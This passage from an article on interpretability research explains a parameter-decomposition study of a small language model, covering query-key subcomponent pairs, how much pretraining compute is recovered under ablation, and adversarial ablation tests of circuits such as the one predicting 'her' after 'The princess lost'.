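The same query subcomponent, q:316, also works with k:119, which responds to punctuation, newlines and some common connecting words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, most strongly at longer distances, though the range differs between heads. Ablating q:316 would therefore disturb both behaviours, while removing one pair's term from the attention scores affects only one. This makes a pair of subcomponents a better candidate for a routing unit here than a single subcomponent. Goodfire's plain-language account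 cautiously describes both pairs only as subcomponents that "seem to interact".

A third case stays closer to head boundaries. Query subcomponent q:308 responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", and is mostly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5 and almost nothing elsewhere. It matches k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds to "there", "here" and, less strongly, "it". These pairs help the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are".

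They aren't precise detectors, because a verb late in the text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. We also can't describe q:308 only by what it reads. It responds strongly to "she was" as well, but usually has no importance there because neither key subcomponent provides a match.

These cases cover three behaviours in one layer of a small model. The researchers did not trace what later layers do with the information or look for pairs in different layers that work together. Their method groups subcomponents only by their importance at the same position, so it can't connect a query to the key it matches, which is usually at a different position.

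### How much of the model survives?

If the subcomponents marked as unimportant really were unimportant, the model would work equally well without them. To express how far it falls short, the researchers found the point in the original model's training at which its loss was the same. They report this as the share of pretraining compute recovered:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
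|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

This is a harsh measure, because loss falls very slowly late in training. A loss difference of only 0.01 lowers the figure from 100% to 82%. For comparison, the researchers cite 10% for a large SAE in a single layer of GPT-4, although percentages from different models are hard to compare. But the difference between 82% and 8–27% shows that the pieces marked as unimportant still affect the loss.

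A bigger problem is that, in the adversarial test, some ways of weakening supposedly unimportant subcomponents made the model far worse than a random guess. With 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 with 80 steps, 25 with 160 and 40 with 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most about 10.8, if we measure it from the original predictions.

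### Does a better trade-off identify the model's own units?

All three methods try to reproduce the model's behaviour with few active units, so they can be compared by their error for a given number of active units. None of the comparisons covers all three methods on attention. For adversarial parameter decomposition, the researchers measured this trade-off only on MLP layers. It beat transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features, but it no longer had a clear advantage when both methods were trained and tested on the same objectives.

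Even a perfect trade-off between error and the number of active components would not show that a decomposition describes how the model works internally. The Goodfire researchers imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as unimportant on all others, so only one component is active at a time and the error is zero. This decomposition is a lookup table that someone could build from the model's inputs and outputs without looking inside it.

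Requiring the model to work under any combination of ablations rules this out. If unimportant components can stay on, thousands of entries from the table could be active along with the right one, and their combined output would ruin the prediction. The same requirement makes the method less likely to split a general rule into many narrow ones, as Lorsa seems to do with induction. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

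A small explanation can also be misleading. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, but the smallest set of subcomponents found to predict "her" by itself has six members and gives it 0.895. Some of the six carry the subject's gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last layer's previous-token attention. The others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

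A circuit that does better than the full model, as this one does, has probably left something out. When the worst combination of other subcomponents was switched back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When the search required a circuit that could withstand such combinations, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability was 0.443. The original six had left out whatever suppresses the model's competing predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that this casts doubt on other circuits found without adversarial ablations. If this is right, those could include circuits built with learned masks, such as the ones for singular directions in GPT-2.

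The argument for adversarial tests is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how strong the adversary should be. A model in superposition has many inactive circuits that each add a little noise. For example, 1,000 circuits that each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 at random would typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction. If an adversary removed all the negative contributions, the total would be about 5. Even a correct decomposition could therefore fail a strong enough test, and the researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable.

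They have no rule for how much is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. Noise probably doesn't fully explain the failures at 160 steps, though, because the evaluation used the same adversarial settings for all 128 texts in a batch to stop the search from exploiting noise in any one of them.
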